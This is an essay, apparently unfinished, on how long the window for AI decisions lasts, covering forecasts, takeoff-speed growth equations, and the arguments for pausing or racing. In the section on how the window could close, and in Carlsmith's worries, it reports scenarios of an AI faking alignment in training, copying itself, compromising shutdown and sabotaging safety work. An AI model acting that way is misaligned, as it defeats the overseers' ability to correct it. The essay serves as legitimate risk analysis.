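# Is the critical window for AI decisions really short, or is the urgency overstated?

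## What is the critical window, and what would close it?

The critical window is the period in which human choices can still change how the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) turns out. Some researchers and campaigners believe it will last only months or a few years, and some of them conclude that a small group must decide quickly. Others think there is more time, or that talk of urgency is itself harmful because it speeds up a race or bypasses public consent. Very capable AI is loosely called artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and superintelligence if it does nearly all such work better than any person.

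Estimates of the time left vary widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives roughly even odds that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone and expects human actions over the next two to ten years to decide whether it does. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. These estimates are hard to compare because Irving gave a deadline for action, Christiano the odds of a certain kind of system, and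 Erdil a date for machines taking over work.

### Where the window begins and ends

The critical window opens when decisions about AI start to have effects that later decisions cannot easily undo, and by that test it is already open. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to the choice between publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), which lets anyone copy and run the model, and offering the model only through a company's own service. Developers have done both, and each choice has produced a different pattern of control and use.

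The critical window ends at the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, whether or not anyone notices. Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people who plan careers or campaigns around AI need to know the last date on which they can still do much about a takeover. They tend to ask instead when AI will openly rule, giving orders and holding a monopoly on force, which may be years later.

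Kokotajlo's clearest example is a company that keeps a superhuman system confined because nobody knows how to align it, or make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Rivals who don't believe in the danger are about to release their own systems, and there is no time to persuade them. AI conquest might still take years, but nobody has the means to prevent it. Two other examples need no superhuman AI. Weak systems might earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, or AI that is good at little except persuasion might leave the public too divided for any government to take the risk seriously. These political cases look less final to an outsider, since a bad accident can change what voters will accept. Kokotajlo's looser test, the date when people have "significantly less influence" than before, fits these cases better.

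The window may not close on an exact date. Kokotajlo allowed that influence could fade over several years and that this might already have begun. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, adds that nobody can yet measure the thresholds. For instance, nobody knows how many untracked AI chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do.

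The window also depends on who is acting and how. A company can halt its own work in a day, but a treaty may take years to negotiate, so work on a treaty has to start much sooner. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes, but set an earlier deadline for action, six to twelve months from November 2026. In many of the futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment along the way, avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or aggressive pacing (deliberately limiting how fast companies develop the most capable AI) within that time.

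### Four clocks

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the phrase "time until". *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter essay on the latest forecasts, separates six things people may mean by it: the time until a system has some particular capability, until AI has some effect on the physical world, until the point of no return, until AI has taken over AI research with humans functionally out of the loop, until AIs are visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead. The last two come too late to plan by, which leaves four to distinguish.

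The capability clock stops when a system with a stated ability exists somewhere, perhaps only inside one company. When it stops depends on the ability chosen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, meaning AI so useful for programming that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up the AI. In the same group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. They think this will more likely than not happen during 2027.

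A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher and still require its staff to approve every experiment. The milestone of AI research without humans arrives only when people have in practice stopped taking part, including the employees best placed to notice that something has gone wrong.

Effects on the wider economy come later than the technology itself, because diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, follows invention. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay by Ajeya Cotra on Planned Obsolescence, suggests that many people who worry little about AI have come to expect AGI soon, but expect it to transform the real world slowly. On the opposite view, software could improve enormously for months while physical technology hardly changed, so someone watching factories and growth figures would see little until late.

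The critical window closes at the point of no return, which may not coincide with other AI milestones. Kokotajlo thought it might come years before AI doubled the world's output over a four-year period, or before anyone deployed a superhuman AGI. It could also come well after a capability first appears, if people keep control of the systems they have built.

Even a forecast for a clearly defined event can mislead if it gives only a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, but he still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%. Patel reports that neither considered the gap large, and that both thought even the lower figure serious enough to demand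 a workable plan.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

Timelines are estimates of how long AI will take to reach a stated level of capability. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Two hypothetical cases show how much the two can differ.

Suppose AI matches human researchers next year, then improves slowly and takes ten more years to get far beyond them. In this early, slow case, AI is far beyond human researchers eleven years from now. In a late, fast case, AI takes ten years to match them and three more months to get far beyond them, so it reaches that level at about the same time, ten and a quarter years from now.

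In the early, slow case, governments have one year to prepare before AI matches human researchers and ten years to react afterward. They would be almost unready at first, but they could watch the systems at work, learn from accidents while those were still small, and pass a law and amend it if it proved faulty. In the late, fast case, they have ten years to prepare and three months to react. They would have to rely on whatever safeguards already existed when AI matched human researchers, since few legislatures could draft and pass a serious law in three months. The ten years of preparation might also be wasted, because the most alarming evidence would arrive at the very end. Someone who asks only when AI will match human researchers would mistake the early case for the more urgent one, though it allows forty times as long to respond.

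When technology speeds up, people do not, so they have less time to react to events. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour limit would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

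Cotra thinks disagreement about takeoff speed underlies most of the other disagreements, and measures that speed by progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields. On the fast view, AI improves itself to an extreme level within months, then takes a few more months, or even days, to produce technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical side of its own production too, including chips, and the same transformation takes some years. Sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or not at all. Cotra adds that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect it to start later too, so a slow takeoff starting in 2028 is more a useful illustration than a natural forecast.

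*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats speed as much less important. It argues that superintelligence would kill everyone whether it came quickly or slowly, and that a possible fast takeoff matters only because people would have to act before the danger was obvious. Similarly, bacteria that double every hour take a day or two to become visible in a dish, but only a few more hours to cover it. The argument for acting before the danger is obvious is sound. The claim that speed does not affect the outcome is harder to accept, because it assumes that people would not make good use of extra years. Cotra, by contrast, would welcome even one or two years to absorb each wave of change.

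### How the window could close

Most warnings that the window will close are about loss of human control. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways this might happen. In the first, an AI system whose goals conflict with human interests behaves well during training to avoid correction, and by the time anyone discovers the deception, it has copied itself widely and compromised the means of shutting it down. In the second, which is slower, people hand one function after another to AI because it does the job better, until they no longer govern much.

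The window could also close for nearly everyone while some people stayed in charge. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopaedia entry that draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines the term as a superiority great enough for complete world domination. Takeoff speed affects whether anyone could gain such an advantage. Cotra reasons that if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country could probably impose its will on the rest.

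Much then depends on whom the AI obeys. Instruction-following AI is built to do what its authorised users tell it, not to act on values of its own. Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* considers it the most likely design for the first AGI, partly because it lets the builders keep control, though developers today also train their models to refuse harmful requests. A perfectly obedient system could still carry out foolish or malicious orders. Dictators have so far needed soldiers and officials, who can desert them, and an army of obedient machines would remove that check.

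Whoever holds power might then make their values or institutions permanent. People change their minds and die, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an AI system's values could be stored and copied unchanged, as a constitution or scripture can. They also imagine automated treaties that keep binding two countries after both regret them. Even without bad intentions, a hasty decision could become permanent if the technology existed to enforce it indefinitely.

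Ordinary rules can also become entrenched, though less completely. The internet still runs on early technical protocols, and the last significant international agreement on outer space lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Legislatures can amend laws, so this kind of entrenchment mostly makes it harder to change course. Some agreements, however, are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner has no reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that follow superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could agree in advance to share.

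Governments might lose the tools for preventing these outcomes before any of them arrives. Barnett lists 15 ways this could happen and judges four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. The reasons for the worst ratings are concrete. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find, while running the finished model may take only a few. Nobody has a way to prove to a rival state that every copy of a model is gone. Better training methods, which nobody can uninvent, also keep reducing the number of chips that a developer needs.

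### What the length depends on

The dispute about how long this will take is mainly about takeoff speed and race dynamics. The disagreement about takeoff speed is in particular about whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, could become an intelligence explosion that compresses years of progress into months or less. Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors to move faster or cut safety work because they fear that a rival will get there first. The shortest estimates depend on both. Christiano, Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project all assumed in theirs that nobody deliberately slows down, and the usual reason for expecting this is that competitors fear their rivals.

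The two also interact. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could no longer slow down without risking falling behind, even if they saw their own systems going wrong. A developer with a secure one-year lead could use some of that time for safety work, but during a fast takeoff a rival with a stolen copy might need only weeks to pull ahead.

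## Why would a short window favour fast decisions by a few people?

The case for letting a small group decide quickly rests on five premises, though people who make it seldom state them all.

1. The critical window is short, perhaps a year or a few years.
2. Some of the choices people make during it are irreversible.
3. Wide deliberation, through legislatures, treaties or public assemblies, takes longer than the window lasts.
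4. A small group can decide well enough.
5. Contested questions about values can wait until there is more time, and better AI to help answer them.

If all five premises are true, it seems to follow that a small group should make the urgent choices now and leave the rest for later. The argument is strong because AI companies carry on with their plans while the public deliberates, and may have settled the matter by the time the public reaches a view. The last two premises make it easier to accept a small group deciding, since they imply that the group will probably not blunder and need not impose its own values on everyone else.

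Most disputes about urgency concern one of these premises. Some people deny that the window is short because they doubt that AI can greatly speed up AI research, distrust forecasts of the window's timing, or expect slow diffusion to give society more time. Supporters of a pause often agree that the window is short but think people can lengthen it, which would leave room for wide deliberation. Critics of talk about an AI race add that acting on the first premise may make it true, because a country that hurries for fear of a rival gives the rival a reason to hurry too. Those who accuse companies and governments of using urgency to escape oversight are challenging the fourth premise, since a group that gains from avoiding scrutiny is a poor judge of whether there is time for it.

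The fourth premise also raises an unstated question of legitimacy. A skilled group might choose well and still have no right to choose for everyone else, so supporters of the premise need to show that the emergency gives the group that right, or that someone with the authority to delegate the decision has done so.

### Who instructs an obedient AI?

Suppose a company has an instruction-following AI that does research about as well as its own staff. The company can run thousands of copies and wants them to work on alignment.

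Herd's earlier essay *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) explains why a company might start with an obedient AI. Nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough to hand the future to a machine that acts on them without supervision. An obedient AI postpones that problem. Herd compares it to a good employee who, when told to set up a European division, brings the boss several plans before spending the budget. The company can ask the AI what it believes and tell it to be honest, then shut it down and retrain it if the answers look wrong. Even a partly aligned AI could therefore help its makers align it better. People could agree on some obvious improvements soon and take much longer to decide what they want for the distant future.

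The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), explains why the company would want to start soon. AI that speeds up its own improvement could also speed up the work of making it safe. If it speeds up only its own improvement, safety research falls steadily behind. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a stage when AI can greatly improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The plan is to reach that stage, stay there as long as possible and have the AI do an enormous amount of safety work. Besides alignment research, that work might include strengthening cybersecurity, forecasting risks and helping rival states design agreements they can verify.

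Some questions, most basically whom the AI obeys, must be settled before the first day ends. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* calls this person or group the principal, and raises several problems for which Herd has no good solution. The AI must recognise its principal even if someone impersonates them, and must know whose order counts if members of a group disagree and who takes over if the principal dies. If nobody decides these things deliberately, the company's executives will probably end up in charge, perhaps with a few officials. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents a detailed fast-takeoff scenario in which, if alignment succeeds, power similarly passes by default to a double-digit number of technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

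The company also has to decide how the AI should rank its orders. An AI whose only goal is to finish its latest task has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change the task. Herd suggests standing orders that put shutting down on command first, staying open to new instructions second and the current task third, but admits that this feels like a clumsy hack.

Another decision is what the AI should refuse to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an AI told both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders. How confident must the AI be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses? This question about values and power is contested, but the AI will need some answer before it receives its first such order.

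The company can leave other matters for later, including what an AI acting on its own values should eventually do with the world. It also doesn't need a finished method for giving an AI such values, because finding one is part of the work it wants the AI to do.

Even this limited postponement could fail. Carlsmith has three main worries:

- People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad.
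- An AI that wants power may sabotage safety work while doing other work well.
- An AI capable enough to help may already be capable enough to take over.

AI may also learn to improve AI well before it becomes useful for safety, or become useful for safety only when very little time is left. Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, offers no clever solution to this. People would have to make the time, so Carlsmith still considers restraint in developing AI extremely important.

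Herd's proposal also depends on having enough time. It assumes a slow takeoff, lasting months or years, and Herd thinks a fast one might make it unworkable. This is awkward for the wider argument because its first and fifth premises are in tension. If takeoff lasts two months, the case for quick decisions by a few people is at its strongest, but those people have little chance of getting useful help from AI before their mistakes become permanent.

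An obedient AI might not make the people it obeys wise, either. One reader replied to Herd that if people don't want to hear unwelcome truths, ordering the AI to tell the truth may not help. On a question with no quick test, such as whether an alignment method will still work on a superintelligence, the AI could tell them what they want to hear and even believe it. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about governments, whose leaders could already listen to impartial experts but often choose advisers for loyalty or ideology. Herd thinks people will most likely solve the technical problem and then fail at the social one, and that pausing development would probably be wiser than trying any of this.

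A small group could at least work under supervision. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block key decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Such a board could probably meet within days, so a short window doesn't justify going without one. But technical experts have no special authority over questions of value, and the board would not settle whom the AI should serve.

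### What can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse have examined the fifth premise in more detail than most. They are responding to people who think alignment is the only problem worth working on now, because nothing else matters if it fails and superintelligence can solve everything else if it succeeds. They agree that some problems can wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for instance, expanding the search for drugs by hand today has limited value.

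They give two main reasons why other problems can't wait. Some will arrive before AI can deal with them, and others will arrive later, after the best chance to prepare for them has passed. The table shows how their reasoning applies to particular cases.

| Problem | Can it wait for aligned superintelligence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new drugs by hand | Mostly yes | AI would soon outdo the early work |
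| Nanotechnology and technology that shapes people's preferences | Mostly yes | Both will probably come late, though a few people should build expertise now |
| Governing settlement beyond the Solar System | Yes, if states first agree not to send probes | An early ban would leave time to deliberate with AI's help |
| AI that damages public reasoning | No | It may come before AI that can help govern it |
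| Seizure of power by people using AI | No | Less advanced AI may be enough, and the winners would control what comes later |
| Rules for autonomous weapons and outer space | No | Countries are setting precedents now |
| Who leads governments and AI companies | No | Replacing leaders can take months or years |
| Agreements to share power | No | The eventual winner will have no reason to sign |

Of these dangers, a seizure of power matters most to the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, because an AI-assisted coup is easier for people who already have money, office or soldiers. Nobody could then ask superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because those who had seized power would be giving it instructions. Americans will find it easier to agree on limits to power at home before they know who is likely to win, as with a deal between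 the United States and China.

Preparation can also change the help that people get from AI. Many officials who handle sensitive matters can't easily use the best models because of procurement and data rules, which governments could fix before a crisis. Developers are also deciding now whether their models flatter users or challenge them, and models that later advise presidents may behave the same way. If everything else is moving fast, getting useful advice a few months earlier could matter a great deal.

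These are judgements about technologies that mostly don't exist yet, so the order could turn out differently. Nanotechnology might come early, for example. But the reasoning about power doesn't depend on exact dates, and it seriously weakens the fifth premise. People can probably postpone deciding what an ideal future would look like, but not who controls the AI, what limits apply to those people and how anyone could remove them. These are among the most contested political questions, and a small group that promised to leave values for later would still have to answer them from the start.

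### How long does wide deliberation take?

The European Union's AI Act shows how slow ordinary legislation can be. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member governments, took until December 2022 to agree on its position, and another year to reach a provisional deal with the European Parliament. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, three years and three months after the proposal. A law proposed today that moved at the same pace would come into force around March 2030.

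Even then, many of its rules did not apply at once. Companies were supposed to meet the main requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, by August 2026. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards they needed were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing (Niestadt, 2026), adds that countries were late in naming the authorities responsible. The EU has now moved that deadline to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the original proposal.

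But the law that moved the deadline took only eight months, from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026. This slightly overstates how fast the EU can act, because amending a law is easier than writing one and the main effect was to give companies more time. However, the law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed it.

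In an emergency, legislatures can move faster still. In *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recalls that the United States went from dismissing Covid to shutting down within weeks, while Congress approved spending worth more than a tenth of the country's annual output. He also calls the response late, crude and blunt. Even then, some procedures kept their usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice.

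Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence and make recommendations, take less time than passing a major law. Ireland's assembly considered abortion over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. France's convention on climate policy, with 150 members, met from October 2019 to June 2020. Acting on the recommendations took longer. Irish voters did not change their constitution until May 2018, and France did not pass its climate law until August 2021.

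Whether wide deliberation is too slow therefore depends on the procedure and the length of the window. Jurkovic's deadline of six to twelve months from November 2026 leaves no time for another AI Act, but it might leave time for a citizens' assembly or a narrow law if work began almost at once. If full automation comes in 2040, Erdil's median estimate, the EU could pass about four AI Acts in succession by then.

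People can also deliberate before a decision is needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. A legislature could decide now what should happen at that point. Officials would then only have to judge whether it had been reached.

Some decisions would still have to be made before any legislature could debate them. Aschenbrenner imagines a project whose safety tests have become hard to interpret. Its leaders consider delaying the next training run by three months, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. Legislatures also leave individual military operations to others, but they can decide beforehand who commands, what is forbidden and who must be told. The third premise is a good reason to let a few people make urgent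 operational decisions, but a much weaker reason to let them write the rules they work under.

### Racing or pausing

Even people who accept all five premises may disagree about what the small group should do. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the 2024 series, Aschenbrenner expected AGI in about 2027 and concluded that the United States must get to superintelligence first. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and conclude that companies should pause, or at least slow down substantially. Their timelines are similar, so the disagreement must have another cause.

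Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on several further premises. One is that whoever leads in superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, so coming second could be disastrous. Another is that no safety treaty would hold, because a country could secretly restart its programme and gain the same advantage within months. Aschenbrenner also assumes that the United States can build a healthy lead and would be willing to give up part of it, for example by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its systems safer. It is uncertain whether companies or countries would use a lead this way. Finally, the United States would have to use its victory well. Aschenbrenner hopes it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

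Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. If they are right, the winner of the race would only reach that position sooner. They would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which requires competitors to stop as well and governments to be able to check that they have. Researchers would also need to understand alignment better by the end of the pause, or it would only delay the problem.

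Both sides worry that China will steal American AI. Aschenbrenner therefore wants AI development to continue under tight government security. Lifland and colleagues see the risk as another reason not to build the system yet, because a thief could soon have the training method and perhaps the model itself.

There are more options than racing or pausing. Carlsmith sees some advantage in saving a pause for when AI could do much of the safety work, but admits that people have good reason to distrust anyone who promises to race now and pause at the last moment. He describes the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as wanting, in early 2024, a much longer halt that would last until enhanced humans could solve alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention speeding up some AI progress now, on the theory that this would leave fewer easy improvements for later and so make the fastest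 period less abrupt.

These policies would also give the small group very different amounts of power. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, a few officials and researchers would make critical decisions throughout the intelligence explosion. Under a pause, company leaders and governments would have to act quickly at the start, but legislatures and the public could then help decide when and how to resume. A pause is also easier to reverse than the creation of a superintelligence, which counts in its favour if irreversible mistakes are the main worry. Aschenbrenner would reply that falling behind China could be irreversible too.

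## Could AI research speed itself up enough to compress years into months?

The case for deciding quickly depends on the window being short, and the shortest estimates are based on the assumption that AI will speed up AI research. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described how this might happen. He argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

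AI research might not keep speeding itself up, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that a company could automate all its AI research and still see progress slow down. They ask when acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep getting faster without more staff or computing power.

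Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). Whether that would compress years of progress into months depends on how much the extra researchers achieve and how fast they use up the good ideas.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for the capability of AI, and suppose that the speed at which A improves depends on how high it already is:

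dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the rate of improvement and k sets the pace at the start. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially and always takes the same time to double. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if r is above 1, each takes less time.

Economists have a way of working out r. In semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, knowledge grows through research but ideas get harder to find:

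dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the human staff stays fixed, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by about 29%, so progress keeps slowing in percentage terms.

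Now suppose that AI does all the research. The philosopher Toby Ord shows what follows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Let A be the amount of research work that AI does per unit of computing power, and C the computing power available. The research labour is then L = CA, and putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, k, and r = 1 + λ − β. Doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

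The table starts with A = 1 and k = 1 per year.

| Years | λ = 0.5, β = 0.7 (r = 0.8) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | No finite value |

When r is 0.8, the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)^5, which gives a 32-fold rise in five years. When r is 1.2, it is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5. The denominator reaches zero at five years, so A passes every finite level before then. After one year, though, the three cases are still close together and would be hard to tell apart with a rough measurement of capability.

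Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Something outside the equation would stop it first. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

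The critical window depends on how fast A is growing well before any asymptote. When r is 1.2, the growth rate takes two and a half years to double. It takes about four years and seven months for one month to bring as much progress as a year at the starting pace, and by then A is some 250,000 times its starting level. People would have years to notice the acceleration, but very little time after that.

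An r below 1 does not guarantee a long window either, because a sudden jump in research speed can compress years of progress even if progress then slows. Suppose that automation makes research eight times as fast overnight, and r is 0.8. A then rises about 119-fold in the first year, which would have taken almost five years at the old pace. Progress slows throughout that year, but by the end it is still three times as fast as before automation.

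### Why the time per generation matters

Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Many writers treat such an asymptote as inevitable, but Ord shows that it results from writing the equation with a fixed power of A. If dA/dt equals A log(A), for instance, the growth rate rises forever, but A is finite at every point in time.

Ord's more important correction is that AI improves in steps, whereas the equation assumes that every gain feeds back at once. Developers have to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can fit into any period, so A stays finite however much each generation adds.

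An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. Generations lasting 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on add up to an unlimited total, so there is no asymptote. But generations lasting 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year, so infinitely many would fit into a single year. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs if the total time is finite like this and the improvements add up without limit.

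Suppose each generation of AI doubles capability and takes 80% as long to develop as the one before, starting at six months. With no minimum development time, infinitely many generations would take 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months in total, and capability would become infinite at that point. If no generation can take less than one month, development time stops shrinking after nine generations, or about 26 months, and capability then doubles every month.

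| End of year | Generations completed | Capability, starting from 1 | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4-fold |
| 2 | 7 | 128 | 32-fold |
| 3 | 19 | 524,288 | 4,096-fold |

Progress no longer has an asymptote, but the third year still contains 12 doublings, which would have taken six years at the original pace of one every six months. If the minimum were three months instead, the third year would contain only four doublings, or two years' progress at the original pace. The length of the window therefore depends heavily on how short a generation can get, and Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

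Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of improvement. Developers can revise the software around a model in seconds, but better ways of training a model take months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The quick improvements would probably run out without progress on the slow ones. A minimum would rule out the most extreme case, an explosion in the mathematical sense, but it wouldn't give people much more time in the other cases. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year.

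### Scarce compute for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and companies could not build many new data centres during an explosion lasting months. The simple equation leaves out these experiments. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more computing power for experiments, most of them might have to wait to test their ideas.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose labour rises 100-fold while compute for experiments stays the same. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, and compute is already fully used, the extra labour achieves nothing. If the two carry equal weight and can partly replace each other (a Cobb-Douglas relationship, in economics), total research effort rises tenfold. If they replace each other more easily than that, a shortage of compute need not stop an intelligence explosion.

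Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which case applies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and got opposite answers from two models. Labour easily replaced compute in the first, but hardly replaced it at all in the second, which accounted for the need to run experiments at close to the size of the leading AI models. Cunningham and colleagues regard the results as inconclusive.

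People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers would waste less compute, for example by catching errors before a run, testing more ideas at a small scale and choosing experiments more carefully. The forecasters behind AI 2027 interviewed AI researchers, who thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by only 40%. That suggests they could economise considerably, though they were guessing about a way of working they had not tried.

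Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, but some may work only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scales than at small ones. In an extreme version of their model, better algorithms eventually stop helping until the company has more compute for training. They also suggest, less discouragingly, that researchers may have concentrated on large-scale methods because compute kept growing, and might find other methods if it stopped.

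If compute turns out to be a hard limit, progress would stay much closer to the pace at which companies add chips. Total AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. That is fast, but at that pace a window of years would be more plausible than one of months.

### Tasks that resist automation

A single slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and the rest cannot. However fast that nine-tenths becomes, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times as fast. The same limit would apply to AI research if people still had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed.

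In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) builds this problem into the growth model. The usual version counts all research labour in the same units, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

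A self-sustaining explosion requires AI capability and efficiency to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Capability gains alone spread the same AI workforce across too many tasks.

How much the tasks left to people limit research depends on whether doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the tasks. If tasks cannot replace one another at all, total research effort can rise at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's example. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about substitution, the limit is about 370-fold, though reaching it would take unlimited AI labour.

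For each kind of progress, Tadepalli estimates a return that must exceed 1. The return for capability is well above that, at 3.45, partly because the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing quickly. The return for efficiency is barely above it, at 1.07. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. The 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, and the inputs come from past data. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that resistant tasks may be less of an obstacle than the supply of AI labour.

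Thorstad's tenfold limit, which applies if a tenth of the work stays human, would still allow a year of research to fit into about five weeks. The limit rules out much faster progress, but the window for decisions could still be short.

### Harder ideas

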